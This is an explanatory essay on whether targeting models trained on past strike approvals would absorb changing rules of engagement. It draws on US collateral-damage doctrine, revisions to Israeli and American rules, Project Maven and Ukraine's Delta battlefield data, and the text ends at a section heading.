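# What targeting models learn from strike approvals made under changing rules of engagement

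## What does a strike approval record?

A targeting model is software that helps a military choose what to attack. It might pick out possible targets in imagery, rank them, or forecast the harm to people nearby. Such software often uses machine learning, which means it finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Past strike decisions are one conceivable source of examples, because armed forces keep records of targets that commanders approved or refused. Those decisions depend on the facts of the case and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use weapons. Governments revise these orders during wars, so a model that learns from several years of approvals is learning from decisions made under different rules.

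In an invented case, an enemy commander runs operations from a two-storey building with a family house next door. In March an analyst proposes the building as a target, with a forecast of ten civilian deaths. The orders in force set a ceiling of five forecast civilian casualties per strike, so the officer on duty refuses. In May the enemy commander and the neighbours are still there, and the forecast is still ten. But the high command has raised the ceiling to fifteen, and the same officer approves the strike.

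The building did not change between March and May, but the answer did, because an approval combines findings of fact with a rule and a grant of authority. The log records all three as a single word. The findings are that the building is a military objective and that about ten civilians would probably die. The rule sets the ceiling on expected civilian harm, how certain the officer must be of the target's identity, and which sites are off limits. The authority is the power to approve a strike at this level of expected harm, which somebody gave to this officer instead of reserving it for a general or a minister.

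### The law of war and the orders inside it

The law of war is the outer limit. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The duty of precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify a target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour. Proportionality, as worded in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol gives no figure for "excessive", and whether any figure could substitute for the word is disputed.

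Rules of engagement are orders within that limit. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on forecasting civilian harm, defines them as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which forces start or continue fighting. A government may make these orders stricter than the law, but not looser. Its reasons may have little to do with law, and the instruction gives the example of a foreign partner's sensitivities. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the journalist Charlie Savage quotes the department describing its procedures for limiting harm as often "much more restrictive than what would be legally required".

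So both ceilings in the invented case could be lawful orders. But if ten deaths were excessive for that building, the strike was unlawful in March and remained unlawful in May, despite the higher ceiling.

### From nomination to approval

The United States has released much of its targeting procedure, so its process is the easiest to follow. The joint targeting doctrine of the Department of Defense (2018) describes a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment after the strike. The phases overlap, and urgent targets move through them with less paperwork.

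A case begins when someone nominates a person, place or object as a target. Analysts open an electronic folder for its intelligence, plans and legal material. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by checking that it is what the nominator thinks it is. Commanders are supposed to save vetting for cases with a high risk of a mistake. Next, a board validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto one of two lists, depending on whether restrictions apply to them. Parts of the force nominate targets from these lists that they want to hit in a given period, and the overall commander approves a ranked selection. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the side effects.

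Most of the arithmetic in a strike approval is in the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff build it around five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the aim of the strike? If not, how many casualties are likely? The fifth combines a legal judgement, whether the harm would be excessive, with a question of authority, whether the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide.

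Analysts work through up to five levels of estimate. At the early levels they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. If they find some, they try again with tighter restrictions on the weapon and its fuze. Most cases that reach the fifth level do so because those restrictions have not cleared the area, and only there do analysts count people, with this formula:

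casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Suppose the neighbours' house measures 50 by 20 feet on two floors, or 2,000 square feet, and half of it lies within the weapon's radius. With ten people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate is ten. If only the outer ring of the radius touches the house, the factor falls to 0.25. With the same affected area the result is 2.5, which the analyst rounds up to three, and the officer in March no longer has a problem. (The US figure counts the injured as well as the dead, so the "ten deaths" of the invented case is a simplification.)

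The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against treating the result as a precise count. The method leaves out unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs also note that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target, which no casualty formula can detect.

An approval accurately records a decision based on what the approver believed, even if the approver was missing important facts. The trade newspaper Defense Daily describes a US strike in Mosul in March 2017 on two snipers in a building. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the military's documents, the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

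Lawyers advise on a strike and the commander decides, at least on paper. On the first night of the Afghan war in 2001, a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four men around Omar were bodyguards and not civilians. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, who directed the air operations centre in the region, attributes what is evidently the same missed chance to restrictive rules of engagement. "Refused" would be an accurate log entry on either account, so a reader of the log could not tell whether the strike was stopped by doubt about the four men or by the rules.

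Even entries that look purely factual can depend on the rules in force. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009), an earlier edition of the US instruction, defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object was a legitimate target under the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Under that definition, recording a positive identification is partly a judgment about the rules at the time. The 2015 glossary defines the term by identification techniques, such as visual recognition, and mentions neither certainty nor rules.

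### How a civilian casualty ceiling works

The US called the ceiling the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the Pentagon says it stopped using in 2018. Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the secretary of defense set the figure for each operation through the rules of engagement or other guidance, and regional commanders could set their own if neither had. If the analyst's casualty estimate was at or below the ceiling, the case was "5 Low". If only the night-time estimate was too high, the case was still "5 Low", with the restriction "day attack only". If the estimates for every available time exceeded the ceiling, the case was "5 High".

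The ceiling determined who had to decide a case. A "5 High" case could still be approved, but the decision went to the secretary of defense or the president unless they had delegated it. The Department of Defense says nobody should settle such a case "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Gersten, who later became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, phoned his superiors when he expected a strike to exceed his ceiling. He sometimes woke the head of US Central Command at night to ask for authority up to fifteen. He told Defense Daily that they left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". By his account, the ceiling determined whom he had to call but never stopped a strike. But this is one officer's memory, and it covers only the strikes he thought worth a call. It would leave out any that staff dropped because the forecast was too high.

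Other limits were closer to a prohibition. Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners for the strikes in Syria could wait more than 45 days for an approval, because they could not attack some targets unless they were completely certain of causing no collateral damage. A commander can meet such a limit by gathering more evidence or waiting for the civilians to leave, but otherwise the target stays off the list.

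### What a refusal can mean

In the invented case, the March entry means that the strike was not approved at that officer's level. The officer could have sent the case up, and a general might have approved it the same afternoon with the ceiling still at five. A finding that a strike is unlawful is different, because no commander at any level can overrule it. A log with a single outcome column records both refusals the same way.

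A target may also be refused or left unstruck for other reasons. A commander may leave it alone because the intelligence agencies learn more by listening to it. A draft list may hold more targets than there are aircraft, and the lowest-ranked targets may go unstruck for that reason alone. Sometimes the person with the weapon declines to use it. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town where an American convoy had come under fire. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the firing positions would have complied with the law and his rules of engagement, but he feared for the people in nearby buildings and the fire did not seem to be hitting anyone. He held off, and a gunship dealt with the positions 15 minutes later.

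The level of authority needed to approve a strike can change. Early in the Afghan war, by Deptula's account, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. A "yes" from that period went through a different approval process from a "yes" that a duty officer gave under delegated authority, even if the two targets looked alike.

### Features, labels and the missing rule

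Supervised learning is machine learning from examples paired with answers. The features of an example are the facts the software receives about it, such as the type of building, the distance to the nearest house and the forecast of civilian deaths. The label is the answer the model should learn to predict, here 1 for an approved strike and 0 for a refused one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its predictions fit the labels as closely as it can. For a new case, the trained model returns a score, such as 0.8, which its designers may read as the probability that the label would be 1.

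Someone must then choose a cut-off, and the software puts forward every case that scores above it. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 produces more cases, although the model hasn't changed. The cut-off applies to the model's prediction of what people would have decided, whereas the casualty ceiling applied to the forecast of harm when those people made the original decisions.

Training rewards the model only for matching the labels. If a 0 sometimes means that a strike was unlawful and sometimes that it needed a general's approval, the model can't tell the two apart unless the features distinguish them.

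Let *x* be the features of a case, *r* the rule in force at the time, including who held authority to approve, and *y* the recorded answer. The answer depends on both *x* and *r*, but two officers may disagree about the same case under the same orders, so P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *r*) denotes the chance of an approval given the case and the rule. To consider the ceiling alone, let *c* be the forecast of civilian deaths and *k* the ceiling under rule *r*. An officer without higher authority may approve only if *c* is no greater than *k*. In March *c* was 10 and *k* was 5, so *y* was 0. In May *c* was still 10 but *k* was 15, and *y* was 1. A table with only *x* and *y* shows the same case with two contradictory answers.

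Judging by the published paperwork, *r* would often be missing from such a table. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's quick guide for analysts includes a form for the final collateral damage estimate, with spaces for the level reached, the "low" or "high" result, the weapon and its restrictions, the recommended direction of attack and the casualty estimate. It has no space for the ceiling, which is given in separate orders. Troops in the field usually give their estimates aloud, and the instruction only recommends writing them down afterwards. Anyone who wanted *r* in the data would probably have to get it from the orders of the day and add it to each case.

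*x* can also depend on *r*. The "low" or "high" on that form depends on the rules as well as the building, so the invented building would be "high" in March and "low" in May. The same can happen with newer software. Engineers at Palantir, an American data company, showed Air & Space Forces Magazine a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses the search radius and most of the data sets, so "no civilian sites found" can mean different things in two commands, or in the same command after someone changes the settings.

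## How much have the rules for approving strikes changed?

In the invented case, only the ceiling changed, from five to fifteen. In real revisions, a single order could raise the ceiling, let a more junior officer approve strikes, and allow attacks on new kinds of people. Governments keep most of these orders secret, so the public history relies on released extracts, testimony and leaks, and for some periods it doesn't include the ceiling. The most exact public record is of Israel's rules.

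### Israel's orders in Gaza

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the Israeli high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, describes that order and its successors, drawing on a New York Times investigation with more than 100 interviews. Most of the soldiers and officials spoke anonymously. But the Times checked the orders with officers who knew their content, and the military acknowledges that its rules changed. The limit for an officer acting without special permission moved as follows:

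| Period | Civilians an officer could put at risk | Targets to which the limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Mostly senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20 | All Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters and a wide range of military sites |
| From 5 November 2023 | 10 | Low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
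| By late January 2024 | 10 | Nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

The list of targets grew along with the ceiling to include lookouts, money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and tunnel entrances, many of them inside homes. Officers needed a senior commander's authorization to strike a target too close to a school or health facility, and they regularly got it. Four officers involved in choosing targets said that generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians.

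On the night of 8 October the high command also set a daily limit for all strikes in Gaza combined, allowing them to endanger up to 500 civilians in total. It removed the limit two days later. Officials called it a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. While the limit was in force, whether a strike was approved could depend on how many others had gone ahead that day.

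The method for forecasting civilian deaths changed too. In previous campaigns officers commonly watched the building they meant to hit. After 7 October they routinely used a cruder method, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that the building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. In November 2023, when Zeitoun was largely deserted, a strike there hit a house where 52 people had crowded into two floors. The formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Forecasts of five deaths in an older file and in one from that autumn may therefore come from different methods.

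Standards of proof varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said other units accepted a man's listing in Lavender, a database of suspected militants, as proof. The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on the database alone.

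Israel targeted one man both before and after the change. In August 2014 it attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers first phoned two neighbours with warnings, then dropped a small projectile on the house, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. The order of 7 October made these "roof knocks" optional, and officers say they became rare. On 10 October an aircraft struck his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his family. The house and the war were different, but few real cases come this close to the invented case.

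Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. The monthly average fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 from February to May 2024. One strike can use several munitions, so these are not counts of approvals. But a log of strike decisions from the war would very probably contain far more from the weeks when the rules were loosest than from any later period of the same length.

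A senior officer said the military loosened the rules in response to a threat to Israel's existence. Israel's leaders also feared an invasion from Lebanon at the time. In a statement to the Times, the military cited the scale of the Hamas attack, militants hiding among civilians and the tunnels, and maintained that Israeli forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". Kingsley gives no official reason for the tightening, which came amid a global outcry and as Israel began to save ammunition.

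### Afghanistan

American rules in Afghanistan loosened and tightened at different times. Deptula recalls that a four-star general approved every bomb at the start of the war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO and US forces, tightened the rules on air strikes near homes. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, commanders could bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions. They could still defend themselves, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported, but McChrystal ordered them to break off a fight if pursuing it meant calling in fire that would endanger civilians. He wanted to avoid "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by alienating the population.

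Under these restrictions, troops had to treat anyone who was not carrying a weapon or planting a bomb as a non-combatant, according to Task & Purpose's *What Mattis’ new rules of engagement mean for the war in Afghanistan*. Taliban fighters learned to ambush troops, drop their guns and leave. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that troops complained they could not call in strikes on buildings where they suspected Taliban were hiding.

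McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, replaced the directive on 1 August 2010. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, published extracts in which he told troops to protect the Afghan people but also to "take the fight to the enemy". Petraeus issued another version in July 2011. That November the NATO-led force, ISAF (2011), announced his successor's revision, the fourth version in under two and a half years.

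The larger change came in 2017. Until then, a strike on Taliban forces depended on how close they were to Afghan troops or their American advisers. Defense Secretary James Mattis told senators on 3 October that he had removed this condition because it kept the military from using its air power fully, according to Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017). *Mattis Discloses Part of Afghanistan Battle Plan*, a New York Times story archived by News Sniffer, explains that aircraft could now attack militants simply for belonging to the group. A Taliban fighter far from any patrol therefore became a permissible target even if his behavior had not changed.

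Even the date of this change is uncertain. Mattis spoke of the restrictions as already gone, while the Times headline described a battle plan that had not yet taken effect. Anyone sorting old approvals by the rule in force would need to know when the order reached the people making the decisions, which may differ from the announcement date by weeks.

### Iraq and Syria

Early in the air campaign against Islamic State, the explicit limit on expected civilian casualties was zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* quotes it as "NCV = 0" from the report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq. Only senior military leaders or their superiors could approve a strike above that limit.

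By April 2016 commanders could approve strikes that risked more civilian casualties, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). The change fitted a more aggressive strategy that Defense Secretary Ash Carter had announced the previous October, which included plans to retake Ramadi, mount more raids and put pressure on Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria. The public record is less precise about the new ceilings than about the old one. Gersten made night-time calls for authority up to fifteen, so his own limit was probably somewhere below that.

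Washington also delegated more of the decisions in this campaign. According to The Soufan Center, a security research group, an official review concluded that this was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. The government was reviewing its own conduct, but it had strike files that outsiders lacked.

Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that the casualty ceiling was not a war crime in itself, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a guilty state of mind. Graham adds that commanders must not rely on the ceiling, even as a presumption, to decide whether a strike is proportionate.

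The Pentagon removed these numbers from its doctrine in 2018, and few people outside it noticed. Defense Daily reports that officials and advocates for civilian protection later discussed whether to restore them or adopt a non-numerical measure. Someone trying to match each American strike decision to the rule in force at the time might therefore find a number for some years and only written guidance for others.

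### Strikes away from the main war zones

In places such as Yemen and Somalia, the biggest changes have been to who must approve a strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes the procedure used in 2011 and 2012, known from a leaked classified study. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve a strike, and a single dissent stopped it. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, with no intelligence to the contrary. Expected civilian casualties had to be minimal.

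Barack Obama set out rules for these strikes in 2013, and Donald Trump replaced them in 2017. Joe Biden issued his own in October 2022, which a senior defence official described to CBS News as a carbon copy of Obama's second-term policy. On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored his first-term rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The age of an approval is therefore a poor guide to the rule behind it, and a decision from 2018 may fit the 2025 policy better than one from 2023 does.

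In February 2025, Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, signed a directive at a meeting with US Africa Command leaders. High-ranking officers no longer had to ask the White House before striking targets that already had an official terrorist designation, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). An official told the newspaper that military leaders had found the White House too involved, and too slow when a target might move. A White House spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025).

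Strikes under Biden had typically targeted senior leaders, and the directive widened the range of targets. CBS News could not determine whether other regional commands received the same directive or whether two forms of intelligence were still required. So two American commands may have been working under different rules in the same month.

The White House told Congress that its criteria for who could lawfully be targeted under the main counterterrorism statute did not change in 2025. This is compatible with the CBS report, since policy can be stricter than the law. A strike on a low-ranking member of a designated organisation could have been lawful throughout but approved only after February.

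Somalia has been through several of these changes. In 2017, the first Trump administration designated parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from the stricter rules for places outside war zones. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, reached Somalia that December. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's integration lead in Somalia called the country "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

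ProPublica reports that monitors recorded 21 US strikes in Somalia in 2024, with 189 deaths, and at least 125 strikes, with up to 359 deaths, in the first year of Trump's second term. Strikes rose about sixfold while deaths did not quite double, so average deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. That would be consistent with a longer list of more junior targets, but the totals combine fighters with civilians, so they cannot confirm it.

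People often dispute who counts as a fighter. In September 2025 the US military announced an attack on an arms dealer for al-Shabaab, the Somali Islamist group. Villagers told reporters that the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, a clan elder known for mediating disputes. Signature strikes involve even more uncertainty, since analysts may not know the person's name. They infer that someone is a militant from movements and contacts, the "pattern of life". The Soufan Center says this practice further confuses the question of civilian casualties. One reason is presumably that the inference used to justify the strike can also be used afterwards to count the dead person as a militant.

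### Yemen, the boats and Iran

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, attributes 153 civilian deaths to American operations in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen in April. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) places 80 of those deaths at the port of Ras Isa. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when the department compiled the count.

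From September 2025, US forces also attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The White House says the targets belonged to drug-trafficking groups it had designated as terrorist organisations. The Department of War assessed that these strikes caused no civilian casualties. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for 2025 includes none of the deaths on the boats. An earlier administration would probably have recorded the same crews as suspected criminals.

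The rules for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, are not public; only officials' statements about them are. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March and "no quarter" on 13 March, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* recounts that between those dates, as facts emerged about a strike on a school, he began to praise precautions for civilians. On 26 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reminded his forces in a memo to distinguish civilians from fighters in every nomination and every strike.

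Briefings and reminders may affect how officers use their discretion, even though they are not rules of engagement. A dozen Israeli officers told Kingsley that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after 7 October. Five senior officers independently described the mood as "harbu darbu", a Hebrew expression for attacking without restraint. Such a change could alter approvals even if the archive contains no order for it.

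The staff who check for civilians had also shrunk before the war. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one before officials refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Such teams would normally map where civilians live and update the no-strike list, a register of schools, hospitals and other places off limits to strikes.

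A strike on the first day of the war hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed between 150 and 175 people, most of them children. The school stood a few yards from an Iranian naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that US investigators reached a preliminary finding that American forces were responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Three sources later told CNN that, to save time, officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

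It isn't publicly known whether the no-strike list included the school. But a lower casualty ceiling probably wouldn't have prevented the strike. If planners believed the building was still part of a naval base, they would have forecast few civilian deaths, and even the strictest limit described so far would have allowed the strike.

### What civilian deaths can reveal about a rule

The deaths that follow a revision are an imperfect measure of how much the rules changed. In Afghanistan, the number of civilians killed each year by US and allied air strikes rose by 330 percent between 2016 and 2019, according to research by Neta Crawford of Brown University that AFP reported. Air strikes killed 700 civilians in 2019, the highest toll since the first year of the war. Crawford linked the rise to the looser rules. A US military spokesman called the analysis one-sided and said that it relied on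 disputed data and ignored civilians killed by the Taliban and Islamic State.

The spokesman's point about the Taliban does not explain why deaths from air strikes rose. A better objection is that other things changed besides the rules. The United States was escalating its attacks while reducing its troops on the ground, and Mattis had sent advisers to lower-level Afghan units, which could have brought American air power into more fights. Crawford's own account mentions the falling troop numbers. The looser rules probably contributed, since they allowed strikes that had been impossible before, but the 330 percent rise reflects all these changes together.

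The effect of the 2009 tightening is hard to isolate for similar reasons. Military officials credited McChrystal's directive with a marked fall in civilian deaths, but the Los Angeles Times cautioned that the figures covered only a short period. RFE/RL says that air strikes also fell significantly under McChrystal. Fewer strikes would have meant fewer deaths even if each strike had stayed as dangerous, though the directive was partly meant to reduce strikes.

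In November 2023, Israel's high command lowered the ceiling for strikes on junior fighters in Gaza. By then the air force was running short of the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, two officers told the Times, so pilots had to use less accurate bombs under the stricter rule. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months of the war and over 30,000 in the following year, when Israel was using far fewer munitions. Those totals do not separate civilians from combatants, so they are weak evidence of whether the lower ceiling reduced civilian deaths.

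The evidence for October 2023 is stronger, because the order, the number of strikes and the deaths all changed within days. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that month that each killed at least 15 people. This was almost five times its count for any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. But the higher ceiling came with more targets, fewer warnings and cruder forecasts, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

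Counts of civilian deaths can change years later. In its report on 2025, the Department of War added eight civilians killed in an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and a teenager killed in Somalia that April. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. The Pentagon's civilian protection center has scrapped a database of civilian harm records, according to Turse, while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

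## Are strike approvals used to train targeting models?

There is no public evidence that any military trains a targeting model on its commanders' strike approvals. The United States and Ukraine have described training on images in which people marked vehicles, weapons and soldiers. Leaks and press investigations describe American and Israeli models that learned from examples of known militants. But a military's rules can also affect a model through these other labels, to an extent that depends on what the labels record.

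### Four kinds of label

Suppose a drone films a man loading crates into a truck outside the two-storey building in the invented case. A training example made from that footage could have any of four labels.

| Kind of label | Example | Change in the orders that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Truck" | None |
| Status | "Combatant" | A lower standard of proof |
| Nomination or priority | "Propose for a strike" | A longer list of permitted targets |
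| Approval | "Approved" | Any of these, a higher casualty ceiling or wider delegation |

An annotator can label a truck in a video frame without knowing what the army is allowed to attack, because the correct label is the same under any rules. The rules do have some influence on the data, since they affect where drones fly and which objects annotators look for. If crews mostly film vehicles they are allowed to attack, the training data will contain few ambulances, and the model may recognise them badly.

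Calling the man a combatant is different because, although the law of war defines the category, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's image-recognition models, told the Washington AI Network Podcast (2023) that each campaign's rules of engagement typically set the standard for positive identification. He called this "a policy decision" and a bit of a moving target. So "combatant" in one campaign's files may rest on weaker evidence than in another's, even if the analysts in both were careful. Analysts could reduce the problem by recording their confidence. Whitworth mentioned the defined terms "confirmed", "probable" and "possible", and "probable combatant" keeps its meaning when the standard changes, as long as nobody redefines "probable".

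A nomination adds a judgement about who or what is worth attacking. Israel's order of 7 October 2023 added junior fighters to the permitted targets, so a man whom nobody nominated that August could be on the list by November without any analyst changing their mind about who he was. Priority rankings also depend on a campaign's aims. A command that wants to cut off a city will rank its bridges higher as targets than a command that plans to drive across them.

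An approval depends on all these judgements, the ceiling, and how much authority the officer has. It is therefore the label that depends most on policy, and it would go out of date in the most ways.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed about Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. Shabibi, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that its developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. American special forces at Baledogle airbase there received the software in December 2017, when Somalia's looser rules already applied, so one might suspect that those rules influenced the models.

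The labels make it unlikely that targeting models are trained on strike approvals. The early algorithms identified kinds of objects in the footage, according to a review of Manson's book in Lawfare, a national security publication. The operators found them useless and disconnected them. Later, the models sometimes helped by detecting people and vehicles, though more than half of their detections were wrong. A stricter casualty ceiling would not have fixed a detector that mistook other things for vehicles, because the error was in recognizing what was in the image.

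An object detector can still contribute to a death. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. By Shabibi's account, the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and blew an arm off a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle and drew attention to it, but someone then had to judge that it was hostile, and nothing public indicates that the software took part in that judgement.

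Most American commands now use the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that combines many sources of intelligence (179 at Central Command in 2024). Detection models put a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that it would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

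Users also check the labels that Maven's detection models produce. NGA's public web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to an official statement that these checks feed retraining, listing "increasing analyst feedback to models" among the agency's objectives. The agency also wants to convert analysts' structured observations into labels, and Maven has already generated millions of them. This feedback concerns what is in an image. If an analyst corrects a label from "missile launcher" to "crane", the correction remains valid under any rules of engagement.

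Policy could have more influence on the training that Whitworth described in May 2025. He said the agency was starting to train the best industry models "on the corpus of NGA reporting", according to MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology. Besides naming objects, intelligence reports may describe a compound as a command post or a group of men as fighters, so a model trained on them could also learn the standards of proof behind those descriptions. These reports are not decisions to strike, however, and the agency has not explained what it wants the models to learn.

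Approvals are probably recorded in a form that a model could learn from. *Special Report*, a Janes article by Rozouvan based on conversations with Palantir representatives, describes software that can automate much of the process from sensor to weapon once a human operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. If the software stores each approval with the data about the target, supervised learning could use the data as features and the approval as the label. But neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said that anyone trains models on these approvals.

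Strike approvals would be doubtful labels even if the rules never changed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite a senior American targeting expert who told Bloomberg that Maven let him sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it. At 80 an hour, he would have 45 seconds for each target. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." A model trained on his answers would learn partly from his judgement and partly from the suggestions he had accepted.

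### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has said more about its training data than any other country at war. Its armed forces share maps, video and reports of enemy positions through a system called Delta. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes a constantly growing dataset of five million annotated frames, most of them from Delta. The targets include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. On 12 March 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukrainian companies and allied nations could use such data to train their own models, according to *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). A system trained on the data already analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds about 70 percent of the targets in them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform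 trains weapons on five million frames*.

These are mostly object labels, though "infantry" is a partial exception because it describes a person's status as well as their shape. On a front line that civilians have left, a person in uniform beside a trench is nearly as easy to label as a tank. In a town where fighters wear ordinary clothes, the same label would require the evidence about identity that rules of engagement regulate. A company that used a model trained on the Ukrainian front in that kind of war would be relying on a label learned where infantry were easy to identify.

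Decisions to attack also affect which footage exists. The shared videos show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. This selection hardly matters for a tank detector, because tanks that were attacked look much like tanks that weren't. It would matter a great deal if a developer treated appearing in attack footage as a sign that something was a proper target. The developer would then be using past decisions to attack as training labels, even without consulting any approval records.

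Delta also keeps records of results. *Data-driven warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that users verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets, a quarter of them personnel, in the two months after all of the armed forces adopted Delta. Ukraine has not said that it trains models on these records. They would be a one-sided substitute for approvals, because they contain no refused strikes and a model can't learn the limits of what is permitted from permitted strikes alone.

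### Models that score people

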